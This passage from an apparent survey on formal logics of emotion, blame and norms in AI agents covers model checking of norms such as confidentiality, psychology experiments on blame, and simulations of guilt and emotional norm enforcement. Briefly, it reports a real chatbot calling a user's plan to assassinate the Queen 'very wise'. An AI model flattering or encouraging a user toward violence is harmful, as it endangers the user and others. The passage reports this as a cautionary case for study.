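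Brännström and Nieves also state a theorem that, under the hedonic rules, importance never exceeds attainability unless it does at the start. This does not follow from the rules as printed. Suppose a user is in distress, with low importance, low attainability and low control, and holds the environment accountable. If importance alone rises to high, the user moves to the state defined as sadness, where importance exceeds attainability. No printed rule forbids this step. Brännström and Nieves miss this case because their proof mixes up importance before the step with importance after it.

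The printed code reverses the direction of the relevant rules and does forbid the step from distress to sadness. But it also forbids importance from *staying* high while attainability is low. One of the plans reported for the hedonic rules, from frustration to joy, violates that rule by keeping importance high and attainability low for five steps. The definition, the code and the reported result are inconsistent with each other, so even a correct proof about the definition would not have covered the program that produced the results.

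In one real conversation, a man who later received a nine-year sentence for trying to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II told a chatbot of his plan, and it called the plan "very wise". Brännström and Nieves encode six turns of the exchange, with assumptions about how each remark affects the man's emotions. In their analysis, the chatbot's replies satisfy the hedonic condition but violate the utilitarian one. The hedonic condition measures only whether the user feels good, so someone who checked it alone would have approved the replies despite the murder plan.

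### Checking a record of what happened

Checking a finished record is easier than searching for a plan. The program in *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mendez and Brännström, 2026) reads a text file that lists the possible facts and actions, the rules, and one record, which is a sequence of states and actions. It then compares every step of the record with every rule. The program always finishes, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of rules and the length of the record. Timing tests with one rule and with eight fit this prediction.

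In the main example, people share news on a social network. One rule forbids anyone informed of the truth from sharing a lie, so the program rejects a record in which an informed person does so. A second version of the model adds emotions, and its rule forbids sharing a lie only when a person is both informed and emotionally "aligned". This permits a person who is informed but "conflicted" to share the lie, so the program accepts a record in which that happens.

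Mendez and Brännström present this as a refinement that accounts for context. It may well improve a model of why people spread lies, but as a norm it would excuse a liar for having mixed feelings about lying. The program cannot distinguish these uses because it treats a rule about what people tend to do and a rule about what they ought to do as the same kind of constraint.

Missing facts can also change the verdict. If the record does not include the fact that the liar was aligned, the new rule does not apply because its condition is not met. The same would happen in the office if the assistant's log omitted that a message was confidential.

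The program builds on the language of Brännström and Nieves but does not match it exactly. In their language, a person whose state of mind "facilitates" an action must take it unless something prevents them. Mendez and Brännström ignore such rules, so their program accepts records that the original language does not allow. They wrote the program in the language Soda, part of which translates into the proof assistant Lean. Trying to prove in Lean that the code implements the intended meaning of each rule might catch such mismatches.

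### One norm, from sentence to formula

Consider the norm that the assistant never discloses what it believes someone told it in confidence. To check it, an engineer first has to choose the basic facts and actions. Let $c$ mean that the employee told the assistant about her illness in confidence, and let $d$ be the action of telling the manager about it. With $a$ for the assistant, the norm becomes:

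$$\mathrm{Bel}_a\,c \rightarrow \neg\mathrm{Happens}_{a:d}\top$$

The word "never" means that in every state the assistant can reach, if it believes $c$, it is not about to do $d$. A model checker searches for a reachable state where it believes $c$ and is about to do $d$. If there is one, the engineer can examine how the assistant got there. In the pipeline's language, the corresponding rule is that believing $c$ "contravenes" $d$.

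Suppose the assistant follows a simple policy. When the manager asks about the delay, it mentions the illness unless it believes that the employee told it in confidence. There are four cases:

| In confidence? | Assistant believes so? | What it does | $\mathrm{Bel}_a\,c \rightarrow$ silence | $c \rightarrow$ silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stays silent | Holds | Holds |
| Yes | No | Discloses | Holds | **Fails** |
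| No | Yes | Stays silent | Holds | Holds |
| No | No | Discloses | Holds | Holds |

The formula holds in all four cases, so the assistant passes. But in the second case, it reveals a confidence because it did not recognise it as one. The employee cares about the stronger norm in the last column, which concerns what she actually said. Proving that the assistant meets that norm also requires showing that $c \rightarrow \mathrm{Bel}_a\,c$, meaning that the assistant recognises every confidence.

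Whether the assistant recognises a confidence depends on how well it understands people. The employee may have said "between you and me", or she may have said nothing and assumed that anyone would keep such news private. Engineers can test the assistant on many such conversations, but they can't use the logic to prove that it will recognise a confidence. If it recognises 98 confidences out of 100, the proof guarantees that it keeps those 98 but doesn't protect the other two. The proof is still useful because it rules out deliberate leaks and leaves a single, well-defined skill to test.

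The choice of $d$ is another possible source of error. It leaves out the reply that the assistant knows whether the employee is ill but may not say, which can also give the illness away. A better formula concerns what the manager comes to believe:

$$\big(\mathrm{Bel}_a\,c \wedge \neg\mathrm{Bel}_m\,\mathit{ill}\big) \rightarrow \neg\mathrm{Happens}_{a:\alpha}\,\mathrm{Bel}_m\,\mathit{ill} \quad \text{for every action } \alpha$$

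Now no reply may leave the manager believing that she is ill. This requires the model to include what the manager would infer from each possible reply. The logic of anger cannot do this, because nobody in it learns anything new about the facts from an event. The belief-base logic can, because it has an operation that changes one person's beliefs in private. However, its model checker does not yet support that operation.

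### Correct reasoning from a false belief

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give an example of an agent that would pass a check of this kind and still cause a death. An anaesthetist reads in a patient's chart that he has not eaten for hours. The chart is wrong, and the anaesthetic kills him. They assign a value of 1 to anaesthetising a patient with an empty stomach, −1 to anaesthetising one who has eaten, and 0 to waiting. If she is 90 percent sure that his stomach is empty, the expected value of going ahead is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so she ought to go ahead given her beliefs, but not given the facts.

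This distinction is useful for blame, because it gives the anaesthetist a good excuse, but it is less reassuring for safety. A proof that an agent always does what it ought to do *given its beliefs* would hold for her and would not have saved the patient. Someone also has to check that the agent's beliefs are true, in this case by checking the chart.

In their work on machine ethics, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues openly accept this limit. Their agents are programs written in terms of beliefs, goals and plans, with a policy that ranks the plans ethically. They check that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan available, given what it believes. Their model checker explores the agent's own program instead of a separate description, which removes much of the gap between model and program. The check does not establish whether the agent's beliefs are true or whether the ranking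 is a good one.

This approach depends on the agent having explicit beliefs and plans that a checker can step through. A language model doesn't have these, so an engineer who wants similar guarantees for an assistant built on one has to check it from outside, for instance with a monitor that compares each proposed action with written rules. The monitor then needs its own way to tell whether a message was confidential.

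## Whether the definitions match human judgements

A proof can show that an agent follows a given definition of blame, but it takes experiments to find out whether people would blame someone in the same cases. Researchers usually write a short story, vary one condition in the definition, such as whether the culprit knew of the danger, and ask readers how angry the victim would be or how much blame the culprit deserves. If the answers change, the condition matters. But this method can't show that a list of conditions is complete, because experimenters vary only the conditions they have thought of. It also can't show that a definition holds across cultures if all the readers come from one culture.

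Adam and colleagues judged their definitions by how many emotions they cover, whether they fit the psychologists' own examples, and whether the theorems are intuitive, not by asking people. Some later researchers asked people for their judgements.

### A report that fails to arrive

Bonnefon, Longin and Nguyen, in *Relation of Trust and Social Emotions*, define anger at someone who failed to act as follows, where $j{:}{\sim}\alpha$ means that $j$ does not do $\alpha$:

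$$\mathrm{Bel}_i\,\mathrm{Done}_{j:\sim\alpha}\big(\mathrm{Goal}_i\,\neg\varphi \wedge \mathrm{Idl}_j(j{:}\alpha) \wedge \mathrm{Poss}_i\,\mathrm{After}_{j:\alpha}\,\neg\varphi\big) \wedge \mathrm{Bel}_i\,\varphi$$

Agent $i$ is angry with $j$ when $i$ believes that $\varphi$ has happened and that $j$ has just failed to do $\alpha$, where $i$ had wanted to avoid $\varphi$, $j$ ideally would have done $\alpha$, and $i$ had thought that this might prevent $\varphi$. Agent $i$ trusts $j$ when $i$ wants a result and believes that $j$ can bring it about and intends to. Two theorems follow. If $j$ betrays $i$'s trust and ideally would have acted, $i$ is angry. If $i$ thought that $j$ did not intend to do something praiseworthy and then finds that $j$ did it, $i$ is grateful.

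To test this, 100 people read eight versions of a story online. Mr Boss asks Mr Support for a financial report by the next morning. The versions vary whether Mr Boss believes that Mr Support intends to write it, whether he believes that Mr Support is able to, and whether the report is on his desk in the morning. Mr Boss counts as trusting only if he believes both. Readers rated his emotions on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "totally". Bonnefon, Longin and Nguyen (2009), in *A Logical Framework for Trust-Related Emotions*, give the ratings for three more emotions, apparently from the same survey:

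| Emotion | Report arrives, trust | Report arrives, distrust | Report missing, trust | Report missing, distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Disappointment | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Gratitude | 3.7 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Relief | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Satisfaction | 4.9 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The result for anger is clear. Trust raised anger much more when the report was missing than when it arrived, with a partial eta squared of 0.28. (This measure is the share of the variation that a factor explains, after excluding what the other factors explain.) The result for gratitude is weaker than reported. The paper reports the interaction as significant at $p < 0.01$, but its test statistic, $F(1,98) = 3.2$, corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.08. A second analysis supports the theorem better. When the report arrived, readers expected more gratitude if Mr Boss had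 doubted Mr Support's intention, but doubts about his ability made no significant difference.

Under the definitions of Adam and colleagues, nobody can reproach the habitual thief, because everyone expects him to steal. The 2.7 for anger under distrust is relevant here, because Mr Boss expected Mr Support to let him down and readers still thought Mr Boss would be somewhat angry. Expectation therefore seems to change how strong anger is, as the OCC theory holds, and not whether it occurs. The formula for anger given by Bonnefon and colleagues doesn't explain the difference between 3.9 and 2.7 either. It has no degrees of anger and no condition about trust, so a boss who doubted only Mr Support's intention meets its conditions in full.

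The survey also doesn't test the formula's norm clause, the part that matters most when the formula is used to specify social norms. Mr Support has been asked for the report in every version, so the results don't show how angry Mr Boss would be at someone who had no obligation to him.

About 70 percent of the participants answered in Vietnamese and 30 percent in French. Bonnefon and colleagues found only a small overall effect of language, which is modest evidence that the pattern is not limited to one culture. They could not test the OCC emotion "fear confirmed" because they found no everyday term for it in either language.

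### Intensity, and the wrong emotion

Gluz and Jaques (2017), in *A Probabilistic Formalization of the Appraisal for the OCC Event-Based Emotions*, treat expectation as a matter of degree. As in the model of Steunebrink and colleagues, an emotion's intensity is the amount by which its potential exceeds a threshold. The potential for fear is how undesirable the event is multiplied by how likely it seems. The potential for relief is the earlier fear multiplied by $(1 + r)$, where $r$ is how close the event seemed to happening, and again by $(1 + \text{effort})$ if the agent worked to avoid it.

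Their example is a cleaning robot, Nicky, which sees a clumsy researcher about to tread on it, sounds an alarm, and is relieved when she steps aside. Suppose being trodden on has an undesirability of 1, Nicky puts the likelihood at 0.8, and both thresholds are 0.5. Its fear is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. If $r$ is also 0.8 and we ignore the effort of sounding the alarm, its relief is $0.8 \times 1.8 - 0.5 = 0.94$, about three times as strong as its fear.

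Gluz and Jaques illustrate these formulas with the robot rather than with ratings from people, but readers' ratings of Mr Boss provide a rough check. As the formulas imply, rated relief was higher when failure had seemed more likely, and rated disappointment was higher when success had seemed more likely. The formulas also make satisfaction proportional to earlier hope, so a boss who thought success a quarter as likely should have a quarter of the potential for satisfaction. But readers rated the distrustful boss's satisfaction at 4.6 and the trusting boss's at 4.9. Perhaps they took "satisfied" to mean "pleased", which in the OCC theory is joy and requires no earlier hope. If so, the formula may describe the emotion type correctly but still mislead a designer who relies on the ordinary meaning of "satisfied".

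Words caused similar trouble when Carole Adam tested a working version of the twenty definitions. *PLEIAD*, a program in the language Prolog, infers emotions from an agent's beliefs and desires, and other researchers later built it into virtual characters and robots. In Adam's test, users followed a woman through seven stages of a job application, chose what happened at each, and judged the emotion that the program displayed. The test covered only the twelve emotions about events. Users found the emotions believable on the whole, but some of their objections count against the definitions:

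- When a rival gets the job, the program displays resentment. Several users expected anger, although the rival broke no norm by applying. Either anger needs no norm, or people call several emotions "anger".
- When the woman gets the job and her friend does not, the program displays pity. Some users expected embarrassment. Adam suggests giving each group its own standards, so that the woman could be ashamed in front of her friend, because friends should not compete for the same job, but proud in front of her family.
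- Users thought that people hope for unlikely things, such as winning a lottery. The definition of hope requires that the agent think the outcome probable.

### The questions people ask before they blame

The psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe blame as the result of a series of questions, in which each answer determines what people ask next:

1. *Norm:* did an event break a norm?
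2. *Cause:* did some person or group cause it?
3. *Intention:* did they bring it about intentionally?
4. *Reasons:* if so, did their reasons justify it?
5. *Obligation:* if not, should they have prevented it?
6. *Capacity:* and could they have prevented it?

Suppose the assistant tells the manager that the employee is ill. If it did so deliberately, the employee will want to know why. It may have done so to avoid an awkward conversation, or because she had collapsed at her desk and the manager was calling an ambulance. If the news got out by accident through a shared calendar, she will ask whether the assistant could and should have checked who had access.

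The formal definitions ask only some of these questions:

| Definition | Norm | Cause | Intention | Reasons | Obligation | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and colleagues, reproach | Yes | Partly | Assumed | No | No | No |
| Turrini and colleagues, guilt | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Guiraud and colleagues, reproach | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Dastani and colleagues, blame | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
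| Naumov and Tao | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cao and Naumov | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Chockler and Halpern | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the definitions fully accounts for reasons. Two do so in part, because a modeller can count a good reason as a high cost of acting otherwise. Under the rest, an assistant that reveals the illness to help the ambulance crew is generally as blameworthy as one that reveals it as gossip. The definitions include obligation almost as rarely. Defining blame as the power to prevent an outcome implicates so many people because it leaves obligation out. The fifth question, about obligation, excludes a stranger who could have stepped in but had no duty to.

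The two approaches also differ on capacity, which Malle and colleagues consider only when the act was unintentional. Suppose the harbour robot R2 deliberately takes R1's container, while a fault that R2 has not noticed leaves it no other available action. Under the logic of anger, R1 cannot blame R2 if R1 knows of the fault, but in the psychologists' sequence it can, because R2 acted intentionally and without a good reason. A story like this would be a better test than one for which both approaches give the same answer.

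Malle and colleagues distinguish blame from anger and from wrongness. People can be angry at the weather, and participants in experiments calmly blame invented characters, so anger and blame can each occur without the other. The anger logic covers only anger that rests on blame. People judge actions wrong but blame whoever did them, and in one study fewer than 2 percent of lay definitions of blame mentioned wrongness.

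People who blame someone are also expected to be able to say why, though they can call an act wrong without being able to explain it. *A Theory of Blame* attributes this expectation to the harm that blaming does, and *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* adds that communities set standards for the evidence that blame requires. A formal definition could help in practice, because an assistant that reported a colleague's misconduct could list the belief that satisfied each clause of the definition, and people could check those beliefs.

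Other psychologists doubt that the questions come in a fixed order. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that blaming someone may also change how people judge what caused the event. If so, a definition that builds blame out of cause would leave out this effect. The list of questions may also be too short. *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame* (2025) points out that research on when blame is appropriate has paid little attention to the person doing the blaming. A manager who gossips about the staff's health, for instance, has little standing to blame the assistant for doing the same.

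*Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape* (Niemi and Young, 2014) raises a harder case, in which observers who blame victims may be an exception to standard models of blame. Naumov and Tao's definition can reproduce that judgement, because a victim who could have stayed at home had the power to prevent the attack. This agreement should not count in the definition's favour, because people's answers are only evidence of how they blame, and a designer still has to decide which of those habits a machine should share.

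### Who takes the blame for an order

In *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions*, Mao and Gratch (2012) built a program that infers intention and coercion from what people say and do. The program first assigns responsibility to whoever performed the harmful action. If a superior coerced that person, it moves responsibility to the superior, and it repeats this up the chain of command. Responsibility is high if the person finally held responsible intended the outcome, low if they did not, and medium if the evidence is unclear.

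In a military training exercise, a lieutenant orders a sergeant to send two squads forward. The sergeant objects that this will split the unit and suggests sending one. The lieutenant insists, and the sergeant passes the order to a squad leader, who carries it out. The program evaluates the squad leader first, then the sergeant, then the lieutenant. Because the lieutenant knew of an alternative and rejected it, the program infers an intent to split the unit and assigns the lieutenant high responsibility.

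For the first experiment, 48 students and staff at the University of Southern California read stories about a company scheme that harms the environment, with 30 readers per story. They answered questions about what the chairman and vice president knew, wanted and intended, and rated each one's blame from 1 (little) to 6 (lots):

| Story | Chairman | Vice president | More to blame, by the program |
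|---|---|---|---|
| The vice president proposes the scheme without foreseeing harm | 3.00 | 3.73 | Vice president |
| The chairman orders it after hearing of the harm | 5.63 | 3.77 | Chairman |
| The same, but the vice president first suggests a harmless scheme | 5.63 | 3.23 | Chairman |
| The chairman lets the vice president choose between schemes | 4.13 | 5.20 | Vice president |

The program's answers about beliefs and intentions agreed with the readers' answers with an average kappa of 0.732, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Readers also marked which lines of the story they had relied on, and the program's rules matched those choices with an average accuracy of 0.85. This measure is valuable because a program can reach the right answer from the wrong evidence.

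The largest disagreement was about side effects. The chairman in the second story cares only about profit, so the program concludes that he did not intend the harm. Of the 30 readers, 10 thought he did. In the psychologists' sequence, those 10 would next consider his reasons, and the other 20 would consider his obligations.

Orders excused the vice president less than the program implies. The program passes responsibility to the chairman, but readers still gave the vice president 3.77, and 3.23 even after an objection. Similarly, if the manager ordered an assistant to reveal the employee's illness, the program would assign responsibility only to the manager, but the employee would probably blame the assistant as well.

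The second experiment compared the program with three rivals, on four stories based on Chockler and Halpern's firing squad, in which only one of ten marksmen has live bullets. One rival always blames whoever directly caused the death, another always blames the highest authority, and the third is Chockler and Halpern's definition. There were 27 participants:

| Story | Most common answer | Direct cause | Highest authority | Chockler and Halpern | Mao and Gratch |
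|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commander | All the marksmen | Wrong | No answer | Right | Right |
| A commander gives the order | The commander | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The marksmen refuse, then obey | The commander | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The marksmen may choose live bullets or blanks | Those with live bullets, with or without the commander | Partly right | Wrong | Depends on context | Partly right |

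Mao and Gratch's program did best, but it had an advantage because they varied the stories by intention and coercion, the factors their own model uses. Their scoring also disadvantaged Chockler and Halpern's definition, which gives *degrees* of blame. In the second story, nobody would have fired without the order, so the commander's degree is 1, while each marksman's is $1/10$. Mao and Gratch count this as a failure because it blames the marksmen at all, yet the degrees imply that the commander is mainly to blame, as most participants concluded.

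In the first story, 19 of the 27 participants blamed all ten marksmen, 3 blamed only the one with live bullets, and 5 blamed nobody. Most participants therefore blamed nine men whose shots did nothing, which counts against any definition that requires an individual to have caused the death or been able to prevent it. Chockler and Halpern can explain the majority's answer by what each marksman expected, and Mao and Gratch by each one's attempt to kill. Naumov and Tao's later definition, under which blame falls on the smallest group that knew how to prevent the outcome, also fits in a sense, because nobody knew who had the bullets and so only all ten together could be sure of saving the prisoner. Separating these explanations would require another story, such as one in which a marksman fires by mistake.

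### Blame for a robot

Unlike these readers, some participants in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) judged a machine. Stuart and Kneer recruited 614 people in the United States online and kept 513 after excluding those who failed an attention check or answered too fast. Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story in which Jarvis spreads a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or does not. Then either a dry season makes many people ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers. Participants rated blame and wrongness from 1 to 7.

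| Factor | Effect on blame (partial eta squared) | Effect on wrongness (partial eta squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis knew | 0.219 | 0.189 |
| Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot | 0.038 | 0.001 |
| Whether anyone was harmed | 0.002 | 0.018 |

Participants' judgements depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on whether Jarvis was a human or a robot. This supports the definitions that include knowledge and suggests that a definition written for people may also apply to machines. Participants were also about as willing to agree that the robot "knew" of the pollution as that the human did, even when they could choose the more cautious phrase "had information". But they answered before chatbots were in wide use, and familiarity may have changed how people judge an AI.

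Whether harm occurred had only a small effect on blame, which fits poorly with the logics in which nobody is blameable for something that did not happen. Participants blamed Jarvis for knowingly taking the risk even when the rain prevented any illness. Applying the blame operator to the norm violation rather than to the harm would fix this, because Jarvis violates a norm against knowingly risking pollution whether or not it rains.

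When people fell ill, participants did blame the robot less than the employee or the company. If the robot knew about the pollution, they also blamed it less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that a serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. Earlier work by Malle and others had found that people blame robots more than humans for certain harmful decisions, so whether robots receive more or less blame may depend on the story.

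Stuart and Kneer worry that a robot that learned from people's blame could prefer actions with a higher risk of harm, since it would receive less blame when the harm occurred. The comparison between the two outcomes only just reached significance ($p = 0.047$), and they had not predicted the result. It would need to be replicated before anyone designed a system around it, but it is a reason to check which behaviour people's blame would encourage before training a machine on it.

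## Simulated societies of agents with emotions

Researchers use simulations to study whether a society would work better if its members had an emotion such as guilt or anger. Ratings from people can't establish this, though they can show whether a definition of the emotion fits people's judgements. In the simulations, many simple programs interact for fixed payoffs and copy or learn whichever behaviour earns the highest payoff.

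### A price on defection

*Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated for $\Omega$ rounds. In a simple version, a player who cooperates loses $c$ and gives the partner $b$, where $b > c$. With $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, two cooperators get 1 each per round and two defectors get 0. If only one player cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the partner does.

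Each agent has a counter that rises by one each time the agent defects. When the counter reaches the agent's guilt threshold, the agent gives up $\gamma$ of its payoff to lower the counter. This loss represents an apology or self-punishment and does not benefit the partner. The main analysis compares agents that give up payoff after every defection with agents that never do.

In a single round, guilt makes defection worse than cooperation once $\gamma$ exceeds $c$. With $\gamma = 2$, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets $2 - 2 = 0$, whereas cooperating would give it 1. Against a defector, it gets $0 - 2 = -2$ by defecting and $-1$ by cooperating. An agent that feels guilt therefore does better by cooperating even with someone who always defects, and a guiltless agent can exploit this.

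Suppose a *repenter* defects in the first round, pays for it, and then cooperates. Over ten rounds, the totals depend on whether it feels guilty after every defection or only towards a partner who has cooperated or also shows guilt:

| Player and partner | Guilt after every defection | Guilt that depends on the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Repenter, with another repenter | 7 | 7 |
| Repenter, with a guiltless defector | −11 | 0 |
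| Guiltless defector, with a repenter | 18 | 0 |
| Guiltless defector, with another | 0 | 0 |

In the first version, guiltless defectors take over the population whatever the value of $\gamma$. In the second version, called *social guilt*, a repenter keeps defecting against a partner who shows no remorse, so guiltless defectors cannot exploit repenters.

Strategies spread by imitation. An agent with average payoff $f_A$ copies one with average payoff $f_B$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(f_B - f_A)})$, which is one half if they do equally well and 0.73 if the other is a full point ahead. Under this rule, social repenters have the advantage over both guiltless defectors and defectors who feel guilty but never change when

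$$c < \gamma < (\Omega - 1)(b - c)$$

In the example, $\gamma$ must be between 1 and 9. If it were 0.5, an agent that paid every time and kept defecting would get $18 - 5 = 13$ from a repenter, more than the 8.5 that each of two repenters would get. If it were above 9, the first payment would exceed the value of the nine rounds of cooperation that follow.

Meeting this condition is not enough for repenters to become common. With $b/c = 2$, Pereira and colleagues find that repenters are the most frequent strategy only when $\gamma$ is between about 1 and 1.5, because they also compete with guiltless cooperators, which never defect and so never lose payoff to guilt. At $\gamma = 2$, a cooperator gets 10 with a cooperator and 8 with a repenter, while a repenter gets 9 with a cooperator and 7 with a repenter. Cooperators therefore displace repenters, and guiltless defectors then exploit the cooperators.

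The model's payoffs also depend on an assumption about how guilt begins. When two repenters both defect in the first round, each feels guilty only if the other does, so it is equally consistent for both to feel guilty or for neither to. If neither did, they would defect forever, but the model assumes that both do.

Social guilt is too permissive as a specification of a norm. It treats a partner as a Significant Other, in Turrini and colleagues' sense, only while the partner behaves well or is sorry. An assistant built this way would feel no guilt about revealing the illness of an employee who gossips about other people's illnesses, but most people would still expect it to keep her secret.

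### The cost of watching, and the neighbours

Finding out whether a partner feels guilty takes effort. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, charge socially guilty agents an extra cost $\gamma_s$ and let both kinds of guilt compete. Social repenters now have the advantage over guiltless defectors when

$$\gamma + (\Omega + 1)\gamma_s < (\Omega - 1)(b - c)$$

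With $\gamma = 2$ in the example, $\gamma_s$ has to be below 7/11, or about 0.64. When everyone plays with everyone, the population can cycle between three strategies. Guiltless defectors lose to repenters who watch their partners, these repenters lose to those who avoid the effort of watching, and repenters who don't watch lose to guiltless defectors. Non-social guilt does not survive in this setting.

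Guilt can survive when agents play only with their neighbours, because similar agents form clusters that protect them from defectors. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulate a square grid of 900 agents with four neighbours each, and networks of 1,000 agents in which a few agents have very many links. On the grid with $b = 2$ and a low cost of watching, social repenters dominate for $\gamma$ between about 1 and 8, a much wider range than before. In the networks with $b = 4$, even non-social guilt becomes abundant. But on the grid with $b = 4$, guiltless cooperators dominate over a wide range of costs, so the network would produce some of the cooperation even without guilt.

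A journal version, *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025), reports the same pattern. In Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock, who was not involved, doubts that such results carry over easily to real AI systems, because it is "basically free" for a chatbot to say sorry. In the model, such an apology corresponds to a $\gamma$ close to zero. This is below the lower limit, so agents that show guilt and keep defecting have the advantage.

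### Anger in the queue

Guilt in these models is private until an agent shows it, whereas social norms also depend on how onlookers react. Argente, Del Val and colleagues (2020), in *Normative Emotional Agents*, use the example of taxi drivers with an unwritten rule against taking a customer unless one is first in line. They distinguish four links between emotions and norms:

1. Emotions influence a driver's decision whether to obey the rule.
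2. Obeying or breaking it causes emotions in the driver and in colleagues who see it.
3. The prospect of those emotions enforces the rule.
4. Over time, emotions help the driver adopt the rule as a personal standard.

None of the eight earlier systems that Argente and colleagues reviewed had the fourth link. Their own design extends a BDI agent by storing with each norm the mood that obeying or breaking it is expected to produce and the emotional event that follows. A new driver could then infer the unwritten rule from other drivers' anger. Argente and colleagues note that the same mechanism could also lead a driver who jumps the queue and earns well to adopt a private norm of putting profit before colleagues. They did not test the design, but *Introducing norms in the reasoning cycle of emotional aware Jason agents* (Pérez, Argente and colleagues, 2022) brought it closer to a working program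 in Jason, a platform for BDI agents.

Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2021), in *Noe*, simulated a simplified version of the idea. In their model, 400 agents need food from a shop that serves eight at a time, and they die if their health runs out. An agent can queue or push in. Onlookers respond to queuing with positive emotions and to pushing in with negative ones, which the agent counts as +1 or −1. The mood of those nearby also amplifies the value of its options. The averages over ten runs were:

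| Society | Queue norm obeyed | Deaths | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents always obey | Always | 55.3 | 8.95 |
| No sanctions | 22% | 81.6 | 5.45 |
| Sanctions without emotions | 88% | 169.3 | 2.55 |
| Sanctions with emotions | 99% | 54.0 | 8.95 |

The queueing norm took hold after about 100 steps with emotions, compared with 1,500 with sanctions alone. A half-established norm can be dangerous: in the society with sanctions alone, agents that had not yet learned to queue pushed in ahead of those that had, and many of the obedient agents starved. Twice as many agents died there as in the society with no sanctions. Waits were short in the sanctions-only society because so many customers had died.

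The comparison does not isolate the effect of emotion, because the agents with emotions also estimated the consequences of obeying or breaking the norm, while the sanctioned agents relied on past experience. Tzeng and colleagues attribute the extra deaths to this lack of foresight. The paper reports effect sizes as Glass's Δ, the difference between two averages divided by one group's standard deviation, and counts anything above 0.8 as large. For obedience with and without emotions, Δ is 13.67, which implies a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The value is so high because the program gives nearly the same result every time, so it does not show that emotions would have as large an effect on people.

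### Penalties, warnings and cold looks

*Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) presents a later simulation that more clearly separates the ways agents can react to a breach of a norm. It models a pandemic with 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start, and a norm that infected agents stay out of public places. Healthy agents can react to a breach by forcing the offender into quarantine, stating what the penalty would be ("tell"), expressing an emotion ("emote"), or giving a "hint", such as a cold look. A hint works like an expressed emotion, except that the offender also takes it as a sign of a possible penalty.

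The design keeps the amount of communication equal. In the penalty society, agents impose quarantine with probability 38 percent. In the last three societies, that falls to 20 percent and the softer response makes up the other 18. Over 20 runs, the averages were:

| Society | Infected agents who stay home | Dead | Vaccinated | Goal satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reactions | 61% | 41.0% | 82.4% | 0.19 |
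| Penalty | 96% | 19.8% | 36.7% | 0.26 |
| Tell | 95% | 20.8% | 35.3% | 0.26 |
| Emote | 95% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 0.23 |
| Hint | 99% | 2.1% | 93.6% | 0.31 |

In the emote society, expressed emotions replaced nearly half the penalties. Tzeng and colleagues write that it did worse than the penalty society on five of eight measures, but by their printed averages it did worse on seven. Warnings alone did not help either. Only the hint society, which combined an expressed feeling about the breach with a forecast of punishment, did better than the penalty society.

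The hint society obeyed the norm only slightly more than the other three societies with sanctions (Δ between 0.29 and 0.38). The difference in deaths was much larger (Δ above 5), and vaccination probably explains much of it. No norm required vaccination, and agents with no communication at all were vaccinated more than twice as often as those that faced penalties. The hint society's good health is therefore weak evidence that soft enforcement makes agents follow norms.

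Both simulations by Tzeng and colleagues assume that agents express emotions honestly and that others read them correctly. But agents in the pandemic model can misjudge someone's health, so onlookers may give a cold look to a healthy agent.

### Function without analysis

Every result in the model of Pereira and colleagues would stay the same if "guilt" were replaced with "fine" throughout. The results depend on guilt's function, which is to penalize defection in a way that partners can see, and anything else with this function would produce them too. The same is true of a cold look that lowers a payoff by half a point.

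Simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can't show which logical definition of an emotion is right. The logics disagree about whether guilt requires an agent to believe it could have avoided breaking the norm, but in this game every agent can always cooperate and knows what it did. The game also has no standard that an agent could misunderstand, since defection counts as wrong because the programmer attached a penalty to it.

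Agents could instead derive their emotions from a definition, and researchers could then compare definitions by their effects. For example, under the definitions of Adam and colleagues, agents reproach only breaches they did not expect. In the food queue, such agents would stop reproaching once pushing in became common, so the norm might never recover. Agents using the definition of Guiraud and colleagues, which has no condition about expectations, would keep reproaching. None of the simulations above makes this comparison.

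The closest existing tool may be BEN, an architecture by Bourgais and colleagues that derives twenty OCC emotions from what an agent knows. According to Argente and colleagues, its designers used it to simulate the evacuation of a burning nightclub in Brazil and got statistics similar to the real ones. This is evidence that BEN can model crowds in a fire, but it does not show whether the emotions kept any norm in place.

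### Societies of language models

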